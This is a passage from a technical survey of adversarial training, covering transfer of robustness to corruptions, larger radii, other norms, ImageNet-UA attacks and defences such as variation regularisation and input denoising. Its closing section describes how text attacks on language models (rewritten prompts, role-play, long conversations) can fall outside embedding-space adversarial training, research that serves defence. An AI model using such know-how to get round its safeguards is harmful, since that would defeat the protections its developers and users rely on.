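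Someone who cares only about common corruptions has better options than adversarial training. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of image edits, reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 83.4% for l2 adversarial training. Adding adversarial training to AugMix raised accuracy to 88.3%. Kireev and colleagues chose their settings using the test corruptions, but selecting with four other corruptions gave the same perturbation radius in nearly every case.

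### Overfitting to a noise level

A network trained on random noise to make it robust to such noise can come to depend on the noise's exact strength. Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every CIFAR-10 training image, then measured the loss on 1,000 test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose in both directions, including as the noise decreased toward zero.

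The distance between noisy images and the original helps to explain this. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a typical length of 2.77, and 99.7% of noisy images lie between about 2.67 and 2.88 from the original. Training covers only this thin shell. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 has a length of about 2.22, so it produces images much closer to the original than the shell is, where the training loss does not constrain the network's output.

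The simplest remedy is to leave half of each batch free of noise. In these experiments, that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0% and also improved accuracy on unaltered images. On the ImageNet subset, training with noise on every image gave 46.7% accuracy under corruption, slightly worse than ordinary training, while adding noise to only half of them gave 55.2%. The remedy was incomplete, because the loss still peaked at a standard deviation of about 0.2, where it was about 1.6 times as high as at 0.45. Ford and colleagues drew a new standard deviation for each image instead of using a single noise level.

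A network trained adversarially with an l2 radius of 0.1 showed no such dependence on the noise level, and leaving half of its training images unaltered did not help. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the different objectives, since Gaussian training minimises the average loss over the shell, while adversarial training minimises the worst loss anywhere in the ball, including its interior.

This can't be the full explanation, because their single-step attack also placed every altered image on the surface of its ball. The sizes of the changes probably matter more. The adversarial changes had a length of 0.1, so there was little room between the original image and the surface for the network's behaviour to change. Kireev and colleagues suggest this too, and note a resemblance to catastrophic overfitting.

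These results count against the simple claim that PGD training fails whenever the noise changes. In this comparison, it was the network trained on random noise that depended on its training noise. The PGD-trained network of Ford and colleagues had never trained on shot noise, yet it was 23 points more accurate on shot noise than the ordinary network. The evidence about noise levels is narrower because Kireev and colleagues collected it for small l2 balls, not for PGD training at 8/255.

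### High-frequency noise and colour

Noise also varies in spatial frequency, which is how quickly it changes across an image. Low-frequency noise forms broad, smooth patches, while at the highest frequency neighbouring pixels alternate between lighter and darker. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) tested the effect of noise frequency in *The Shape of Events*, a study of networks that learn from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. For comparison, they trained ResNet-34 networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs in several ways, including with PGD and Gaussian noise.

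| Test images | Ordinary training | PGD training | Gaussian noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.9% | 66.0% | 74.4% |
| Noise near the highest frequency | 44.3% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| Rotated hues, average over ten angles | 61.8% | 50.6% | 62.6% |
| Greyscale | 62.4% | 49.5% | 63.3% |

High-frequency noise lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 1.5 points, compared with 29.6 for the ordinary network. Changes of colour lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy more than the ordinary one's. It was 11.2 points behind the ordinary network on images with rotated hues and 12.9 points behind on greyscale images. Its lower accuracy on unaltered images accounts for 7.9 points of each gap, and its greater sensitivity to colour accounts for the rest.

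Kihara and colleagues suggest that PGD training makes a network rely less on fine texture and therefore more on the remaining cues, including colour. Rotating the hue shifts whole regions of the image together and by large amounts, unlike the small changes in the training ball. Fog also alters an image smoothly over large areas, so the results are consistent with the losses on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

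### Bird recordings

Adversarial training can also help with natural changes in sound. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained networks on recordings that each focus on one bird and tested them on field recordings from stationary microphones, with background noise and overlapping calls. They measured average precision for each species, which is highest when a network ranks the recordings that contain the species above those that don't, and averaged it over all species.

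Across seven test sets, the mean score rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard convolutional network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for a network that compares sounds with learned examples. The gains were largest on a set with heavy background noise, where the second network improved from 0.25 to 0.32. Gains also tended to be larger where the test recordings differed more from the training recordings. The rank correlation between gain and difference was 0.43 for the usual kind of attack, which is weak evidence with only seven test sets.

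These networks were trained on single-step FGSM examples, and PGD was used only in the tests. Their training also perturbed the network's weights, which the ordinary training did not, so the altered inputs may not explain the whole gain. The improvement also did not depend on strong resistance to attacks. Ten-step PGD on the classification loss destroyed almost all of the networks' performance at a radius of 0.05, half the training radius.

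### Spurious correlations

A network can also fail on clean images when a pattern from its training data no longer holds. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most training photographs of water birds have water in the background, so a network that relies on the background will often fail on a water bird photographed on land. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi showed in 2022 that adversarial training can increase reliance on such misleading features. They found the effect for l1 and l2 training, and for l-infinity training when the misleading feature has a larger scale than the genuine one.

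Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied when the effect reverses. They analysed linear classifiers with one genuine feature, which always matches the label, and one spurious feature, which matches it in only some of the training data and in half of the test data. To simplify the mathematics, they trained a classifier on clean data, used it to alter the data in a single step, and trained a second classifier on the result.

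The effect on test accuracy depended on how strong the spurious correlation was and how easily each feature separated the classes. Both l2 and l-infinity perturbations lowered accuracy when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to use. L-infinity perturbations often raised accuracy when the correlation was moderate, and could also raise it when the correlation was strong but the genuine feature was easier to use.

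The soft-thresholding rule for linear classifiers gives some intuition for the l-infinity results. Suppose a genuine feature with a value of 1 and a spurious feature with a value of 0.3 both match the label throughout training. Ordinary training gives them weights in the ratio 1 to 0.3. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.2 subtracts 0.2 from each value, so the ratio becomes 0.8 to 0.1 and the classifier relies less on the spurious feature. If the values are swapped, the same subtraction makes the classifier rely more on the spurious feature.

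Wang and colleagues confirmed their predictions on synthetic data with two features, including in runs that recomputed the perturbations at every training step. They did not test photographs, because it is hard to measure or control how easily a network can separate the classes by each feature in real images.

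## Larger radii, other norms and unforeseen perturbations

Random noise moves an image outside the training ball but isn't chosen to cause errors. An attacker outside the ball can search for perturbations that do cause them, so robustness to noise may not extend to such attacks. The loss in robust accuracy depends on how the attacker's perturbation set differs from the one used in training. An adversarially trained network loses part of its robust accuracy when the attacker uses a somewhat larger ball in the same norm, can lose most of it under a different norm, and can lose nearly all of it under a small rotation.

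### A larger radius

Mądry and colleagues attacked their networks at radii smaller and larger than the training radius. Accuracy at smaller radii was equal or better. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just past its training radius of 0.3, while the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined gradually beyond its training radius of 8/255.

The sharp drop probably occurs because a slightly larger change can cross the thresholds in the MNIST network's first layer. Some loss is also unavoidable. Pixels range from 0 to 1, so an attacker with a radius of 0.5 can turn every digit into the same uniform grey image, and no classifier can do better than guessing on it.

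In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at every radius from 0 to 12/255, in steps of 1/255, and attacked each with PGD-20. The table shows accuracy under attack for some of these networks.

| Training radius | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
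| 0 | 18.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2/255 | 77.9% | 56.4% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| 4/255 | 79.1% | 65.5% | 36.2% | 15.5% |
| 8/255 | 76.7% | 68.5% | 48.8% | 31.2% |
| 12/255 | 71.0% | 65.2% | 52.5% | 39.3% |

The network trained at 8/255 classified 84.6% of unaltered images correctly and lost 8 to 10 points for each 2/255 added to the attack radius, both below and above the training radius. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, measured a similar decline with the stronger AutoAttack. Their ResNet-18, also trained at 8/255, was 47.5% accurate at that radius and 28.1% accurate at 12/255, so increasing the radius by half left it with roughly three fifths of its robust accuracy.

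The best training radius was larger than the attack radius. The network trained at 4/255 did best against attacks at 2/255, the one trained at 8/255 did best against attacks at 4/255, and the one trained at 12/255 did best against attacks at 8/255. The gains over training at the attack radius were 1.2, 3.0 and 3.8 points respectively. Since 12/255 was the largest training radius in the study, an even larger one might have done better against attacks at 8/255. Based on these results, Sridhar and colleagues recommend "overdesigning", which means raising the training radius above the expected attack radius until validation accuracy starts to fall.

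In the earlier linear example, by contrast, the classifier whose training radius matched the attack was always the most accurate. That example assumed unlimited data. A deep network is less robust on new images than on its training images, and a larger training radius may partly compensate for this.

Training at too large a radius lowers accuracy if the attack turns out to be weak. Against attacks of radius 2/255, the network trained at 12/255 was 8 points less accurate than the best one. It was also less accurate on the common corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, at 69.4% compared with 82.0% for the network trained at 2/255.

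### Why two norms can conflict

Changing the norm changes the shape of the perturbation set. An l1 ball of radius 2000/255 lets an attacker move seven values of a CIFAR-10 image from one end of their range to the other, which no l-infinity ball of the usual size allows. If the attacker spreads the same total over all 3,072 values, each moves by only 0.65/255.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that robustness to one norm can rule out robustness to another. Their setting resembles the linear example with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a Gaussian with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is proportional to 1/√d.

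Suppose p is 0.95, and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.02. A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign gives the right label only 50.8% of the time, but the sign of their sum is right 97.7% of the time. Now compare an l-infinity attack of radius 0.04 with an l1 attack of radius 2:

| Classifier | No attack | l-infinity attack | l1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
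| Uses the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The l-infinity attacker can't reverse the strong feature, but it can shift every weak feature by 0.04, which moves their means to those of the other class. The l1 attacker can reverse the strong feature with a change of 2, but reversing the means of all the weak features would take a total change of 400.

Every classifier faces this conflict. If the l-infinity attacker shifts the weak features of an input from class 1, the strong feature still usually points to class 1, but the weak ones now point to class −1. If the l1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an input from class −1, the result has exactly the same distribution, but its correct label is −1. A classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so its error rates on them add up to 1. The same is true with the classes exchanged, so the error rate averaged over the two attacks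 is at least one half, which is no better than always predicting class 1.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for small rotations and shifts of an image, which they model as moving the strong feature to one of N positions. A classifier can ignore those positions and lose its protection against l-infinity attacks, or it can rely on the strong feature and fail when the attacker hides it among the other positions. The average error rate is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 49.

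The proofs concern an artificial distribution, and photographs may contain features that resist both attacks. But the results show that a conflict can come from the data, in which case neither a larger network nor better training can remove it.

### Transfer between norms on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh measured how much of this conflict appears on real images by training networks on one kind of perturbation and testing them on others. For CIFAR-10 they used wide residual networks, an l-infinity radius of 4/255 and an l1 radius of 2000/255. Their rotation attack tried rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels.

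| Training | Unaltered | l-infinity attack | l1 attack | Rotation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| l-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| l1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | Not reported |
| Rotation | 94.9% | 0.0% | Not reported | 82.5% |

Training on l1 attacks gave three quarters of the l-infinity robustness achieved by training on l-infinity attacks, whereas l-infinity training gave only a quarter of the l1 robustness achieved by l1 training. Transfer therefore depends on which norm is used in training, and robustness from l-infinity training, the usual choice, transfers less well here. Almost no robustness transferred between l-infinity changes and rotations in either direction.

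On MNIST, the l-infinity radius was 0.3, the l2 radius 2 and the l1 radius 10. At these radii, an l2 attack can turn four black pixels white, and an l1 attack can turn ten.

| Training | l-infinity attack | l1 attack | l2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| l-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| l1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| l2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

Robustness transferred well between l1 and l2 attacks, but training against either gave no useful protection against l-infinity attacks. The network trained against l-infinity attacks was no more robust to l1 attacks than an ordinary network.

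This last result conflicts with an earlier claim. Mądry and colleagues had used PGD to test their MNIST network, trained on l-infinity attacks, and reported that it kept quite good accuracy under l2 attacks with a radius as large as 4.5. Tramèr and Boneh's l-infinity network, which had the same architecture, also looked robust under gradient-based l1 and l2 attacks, but attacks that need only the predicted labels broke it.

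The reason is that the first-layer thresholds mask gradients. If a unit responds only when a pixel exceeds 0.3, its output for a black pixel is zero and stays zero under a small change, so the gradient is also zero. An l-infinity attacker with a radius of 0.3 can't activate the unit, so PGD in that ball misses no attack that works through it. An l2 attacker can activate the unit by raising the pixel to 0.8, but no gradient at the original image points toward that change.

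The threshold network had a lower loss under gradient-based l1 and l2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks. If training had found the threshold network's solution, it would have counted as a success. The networks trained on l1 or l2 attacks alone happened to reach other solutions, and their robustness appears genuine.

### Distortions outside the standard norms

Many changes that leave an image recognisable are large in every standard norm. Two examples from Dai and colleagues show the extremes of how well robustness transfers to such changes. A recolouring attack, which maps each colour to a similar one, did not fool their l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network on any image it had classified correctly under the training attack. For a network trained on l2 attacks, recolouring lowered accuracy only from 66.7% to 66.5%. A spatial attack, which shifts pixels slightly to warp the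 image, reduced accuracy to 4.4% for the l-infinity-trained network and 0.8% for the l2-trained one.

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used a 100-class subset of ImageNet at full resolution. They trained ResNet-50 networks on five kinds of attack at various strengths, then tested every network against 32 attacks of the same five kinds. The five kinds were l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks, an elastic attack that warps the image smoothly, and an attack that alters the frequency values JPEG compression uses to store an image.

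Training on strong elastic attacks generally raised accuracy against them but lowered it against every other kind of attack. Adversarial training on one kind of change can therefore reduce robustness to others.

Training on l2 attacks gave broader protection than training on l-infinity attacks. When Kang and colleagues paired networks trained at similar strengths, the l2 network was slightly less accurate under l-infinity attacks and more accurate under all the others. Larger perturbations don't explain this, because the strongest pair had an l2 radius of 4,800 and an l-infinity radius of 16 (on the 0 to 255 scale), which allows perturbations with an l2 norm of up to about 6,200.

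They also recommend testing each attack at a range of strengths, because pairing a weak version of one attack with a strong version of another can make transfer look much better or worse than it is. The weakest setting should barely affect a network trained on that attack, and the strongest should either greatly reduce its accuracy or confuse people.

### ImageNet-UA

A defender usually can't know which distortions an attacker will choose. The ImageNet-UA benchmark measures robustness to attacks that a model was not trained on. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes its current version, which has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and uses eight for its main score.

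Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that distorts an image x according to a list of settings δ. In the snow attack, for example, the settings control the intensity of individual snowflakes. PGD adjusts the settings to fool the network and keeps them within a fixed ball. The ball thus limits the distortion's settings instead of the change to each pixel. This optimisation separates the benchmark from common corruptions such as random snow. The score, called UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks,

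UA2 = (1/8) · Σ Acc(A, ε_A, f)

where f is the network and ε_A is a medium strength for attack A. In a study with human participants, Kaufmann and colleagues checked that images at this strength keep their meaning.

The table gives accuracy under each attack for three ResNet-50s: an ordinary network, one trained at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, and one trained at an l2 radius of 5.

| Attack | Ordinary training | l-infinity training | l2 training |
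|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG (changes to compressed frequencies) | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Wood (overlaid rings) | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Glitch (shifted colours in horizontal bars) | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Pixel (coarse blocks) | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Gabor (overlaid striped noise) | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Kaleidoscope (overlaid coloured shapes) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
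| Average (UA2) | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Both kinds of adversarial training help against six of the eight attacks, including snow and glitch, which look nothing like the training perturbations. They barely help against Gabor noise and kaleidoscope shapes, perhaps because these patterns cover parts of the image.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend l2 training as the stronger baseline because of these averages. But its whole advantage here comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, l-infinity training averages 10.4% and l2 training 10.2%. The better evidence for l2 training comes from Kang and colleagues, who tested a wider set of strengths on the 100-class subset.

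More recent architectures score higher, with or without adversarial training:

| Network | Unaltered | l-infinity attack at 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base, ordinary training | 83.8% | Not reported | 9.7% |
| ConvNeXt-base, l-infinity training at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base, l-infinity training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training with extra data | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
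| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

For ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network, adversarial training more than doubled UA2 but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 7.7 points. DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on a huge set of unlabelled images without adversarial training, has the highest UA2, though it still misclassifies nearly three quarters of the attacked images. L-infinity robustness is therefore correlated with UA2 but evidently not necessary for a good score. DINOv2 does much better than the adversarially trained transformer on kaleidoscope shapes (46.2% against 8.1%) and much worse on JPEG attacks (14.3% against 52.6%).

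A larger training radius does not always bring broader robustness. An earlier version of the benchmark, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), used six attacks and a different score, on which 100 means that a network is as accurate against an attack as the best network trained on that attack. As the l-infinity training radius rose from 4 to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, the score against l-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score against the six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. At a radius of 32, that average was 31.8. In the same version, l2 training helped substantially against every attack except fog. Fog also causes trouble for adversarially trained networks when it is not optimised to fool them.

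### Training on several perturbation sets

The most direct remedy is to train on more kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways to do this. The first runs every attack on each image and trains on the result with the highest loss, which corresponds to an attacker who picks the worst perturbation type for each image. The second trains on all the results and averages their losses.

The next table shows how well the first method worked. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in the combination. The second column gives the lowest accuracy among networks that were each trained and tested on a single type, which is the highest accuracy one could expect if robustness to one type did not reduce robustness to the others.

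| Dataset and attacks | Expected without a trade-off | Training on the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and l1 | 66.2% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and rotation | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| MNIST, l-infinity and rotation | 91.4% | 83.8% |
| MNIST, l-infinity, l1 and l2 | 71.8% | 52.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a shortfall of about 5 points is modest, since the l-infinity network alone would score 16.4% on the first combination and 8.7% on the second. Real images therefore allow much more joint robustness than the artificial distribution. The networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so limited data may account for part of the shortfall.

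The last MNIST result is worse because of gradient masking. The jointly trained networks learned the same thresholds as the l-infinity network, which weakened the l1 and l2 attacks during training. These attacks were strong and gradient-based, so training on strong attacks does not by itself prevent gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or using methods that prove robustness, but both require a lot of computation.

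An attacker can also combine perturbation types in a single image, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted l-infinity change. Against a linear classifier, mixing two norm-based attacks doesn't help the attacker. If one full attack lowers the score of the true class by 3 and the other by 5, half of each lowers it by 4, less than the stronger attack alone. This averaging doesn't hold for rotations. Mixing them with l-infinity changes lowered the jointly trained networks' accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing l-infinity and l1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

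The computation needed for the training attacks grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types, which is a problem when new ones keep appearing. Kaufmann and colleagues cite online advertisers who alter pixels to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of advertisements. A defender who retrains has to keep including the old attacks, because a network trained only on the new one may lose its earlier robustness, as happened with the elastic attack.

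There is mixed evidence that joint training helps against attack types left out of training. In the earlier version of ImageNet-UA, training on l-infinity and l2 attacks together took twice the computation of l2 training and raised the best average score only from 50.7 to 50.9. On the CIFAR-10 version of the current benchmark, a method that learns to generate noise for several norms reached a UA2 of 51.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this with 21.4% for the best single-norm baseline, but elsewhere they report 45.8% for an l2-trained network on the same benchmark, so the real gain may be closer to 5 points than to 30.

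Less compute-intensive changes to the training data did about as well. PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures, has a UA2 of only 15.0% on CIFAR-10 by itself, but adding it to l-infinity training at 8/255 raised UA2 from 41.4% to 47.4% and accuracy on unaltered images from 84.3% to 87.1%. Training on 50 million generated images brought UA2 to about 51% for both l-infinity and l2 training, though at half the usual radii.

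### Perceptual distance and penalties on size

A defender can try to define a single set that contains every change people would overlook, rather than list perturbation types. Perceptual adversarial training, a method from 2020, measures the distance between two images by passing both through a trained network and comparing the network's internal activations for each. The attack searches among images within a fixed perceptual distance of the original.

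Perceptual adversarial training covers changes that norm-based balls leave out. A CIFAR-10 network trained with the larger of two perceptual radii kept 64.5% accuracy under the spatial attack, which nearly defeats networks trained on l-infinity or l2 attacks. But its accuracy was only 71.6% on unaltered images and 28.7% under l-infinity attacks at 8/255. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, perceptual training reached a UA2 of 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-based training.

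The distance measure is a neural network and can inherit a network's weaknesses. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, argue that its internal layers respond mainly to the object in the foreground. The measure then rates large changes to the background as small, which biases the training attack towards them.

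They attribute much of the success of perceptual training to a different feature. For speed, the method replaces the fixed limit on distance with a penalty. Azizmalayeri and Rohban keep the penalty but apply it to ordinary l2 length, so the training attack solves

max over δ of [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖₂ ]

The attack lengthens the perturbation while each extra unit of length raises the loss by more than λ. It therefore makes large changes to images that the network classifies correctly with confidence and almost none to images that it confidently misclassifies. PGD in a ball gives both kinds of images perturbations of about the same size.

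They compared methods adjusted to similar accuracy on unaltered images, which matters because a method can often gain robustness by giving up ordinary accuracy. Against attacks not used in training, their method's average accuracy was 5.9 points higher than the best earlier method's on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points higher on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

Their theoretical argument doesn't cover all of these results. At the best perturbation, the worst-case loss rises with perturbation length at a rate of exactly λ, so an attack slightly longer than the training perturbations can raise the loss only slightly. But a rotation can change an image by a much greater l2 length, and the argument then gives no useful bound on the loss.

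### Variation regularisation

A bound by Dai and colleagues deals with larger sets more directly. Let S be the perturbation set used in training and T a larger set that contains it. They divide the network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier, and define the variation of h over a set N as

V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ ∈ N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

This is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images. If the loss changes by at most ρ per unit of change in the classifier's output, and the output by at most σ per unit of change in the features, then

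worst-case loss over T − worst-case loss over S ≤ ρσ · V(h, T)

The original image belongs to both sets, so the worst loss over S is at least the loss at the original. The features at the worst point of T differ from the original's by at most the variation over T, and multiplying that variation by ρσ bounds how far the loss can rise above its value at the original. For example, if the features are the network's raw outputs, σ is 1 and cross-entropy changes by at most √2 times the change in the outputs. If the variation over T is 0.5, moving from S to T can then raise the average worst-case loss by at most 0.71.

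The defender doesn't know T, however, and can measure variation only over S. The bound is therefore useful for training only if low variation over S implies low variation over T. This holds for a linear feature extractor when S and T are balls of the same norm, because doubling the radius exactly doubles the variation. Dai and colleagues extend this to balls of different norms, provided that the extractor does not respond far more strongly in some directions than in others. If S contains only the original image, the variation over S is always zero, whatever the variation over T.

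No such proof exists for deep networks. Dai and colleagues measured 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each of two training norms. In all four pairs of sets they examined, variation over the larger set stayed below a fairly small multiple of variation over the training set. All of these sets were l-infinity balls, l2 balls or unions of them, so the measurements provide little evidence about warping or recolouring.

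Variation regularisation adds a constant multiple of the variation over S to the adversarial training loss. A second PGD search finds the two points whose features differ most. The table shows the effect on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255 or an l2 radius of 0.5. In the last four columns, the attacker may also use the training attack.

| Training | Unaltered | Training attack | l-infinity, 12/255 | l2, radius 1 | Spatial | All attacks |
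|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| l-infinity, regularised | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| l2 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| l2, regularised | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The largest gains are against the spatial attack, which neither network was trained on. But ordinary accuracy falls by nearly 10 points for the l-infinity network and about 3 for the l2 network. The extra search also slows training. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the decision boundary smoother, which may keep the network from fitting some images.

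The penalty reduced ordinary accuracy less when it was added to perceptual training. At the smaller perceptual radius, it raised accuracy against the combination of l-infinity, l2, spatial and recolouring attacks from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy only from 86.6% to 85.1%. However, accuracy under l-infinity attacks at 8/255 fell from 38.8% to 31.4%. On the 100-class ImageNet-UA test, the penalty raised UA2 from 26.2% to 29.5%.

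### Detecting and cleaning attacked images

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and process its inputs. In *DDAD*, Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) train a statistical test to tell batches of attacked images from clean ones, and a denoiser to make attacked images resemble clean ones. Batches that look clean go straight to the classifier, and the others pass through the denoiser first. This avoids much of the loss of accuracy on clean images that adversarial training causes.

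The design relies on another bound. The error rate on attacked images is at most the error rate on clean images plus a measure of the distance between the two distributions. An attacker who tries to avoid detection by making attacked images statistically similar to clean ones therefore also limits how much the attack can raise the error rate.

Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including under attacks that take the detector and denoiser into account. They also report good results on unseen attacks transferred from other networks. But their analysis assumes norm-bounded changes, and the denoiser learns from examples of particular attacks, so a rotated or snow-covered image could pass through it without becoming easier to classify. Given how earlier detectors and denoisers fared, the results also need the long public testing that PGD-trained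 networks have had.

### Language models and perturbed embeddings

With language models, even the training ball is hard to relate to what an attacker can do. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and converts each one into a list of numbers, its embedding. Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, but embeddings can, so a developer can run PGD on the embeddings, or on the activations in a later layer, and train the model to behave well throughout a small ball around them.

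The training attacker is stronger than a real one in one respect, because most points in such a ball correspond to no text. It is also weaker, because it can't make some changes that a real attacker can. Replacing a word moves its embedding to that of another token, which may lie well outside the ball. Adding a sentence changes the number of embeddings, so the new prompt isn't a point in the original space at any radius. Protection against rewritten prompts, role-play or a long conversation therefore has to come from transfer, as protection against rotation does for an image classifier trained on l-infinity attacks. The min-max objective doesn't guarantee this transfer, so a model with low loss under embedding attacks still needs to be tested with real text.
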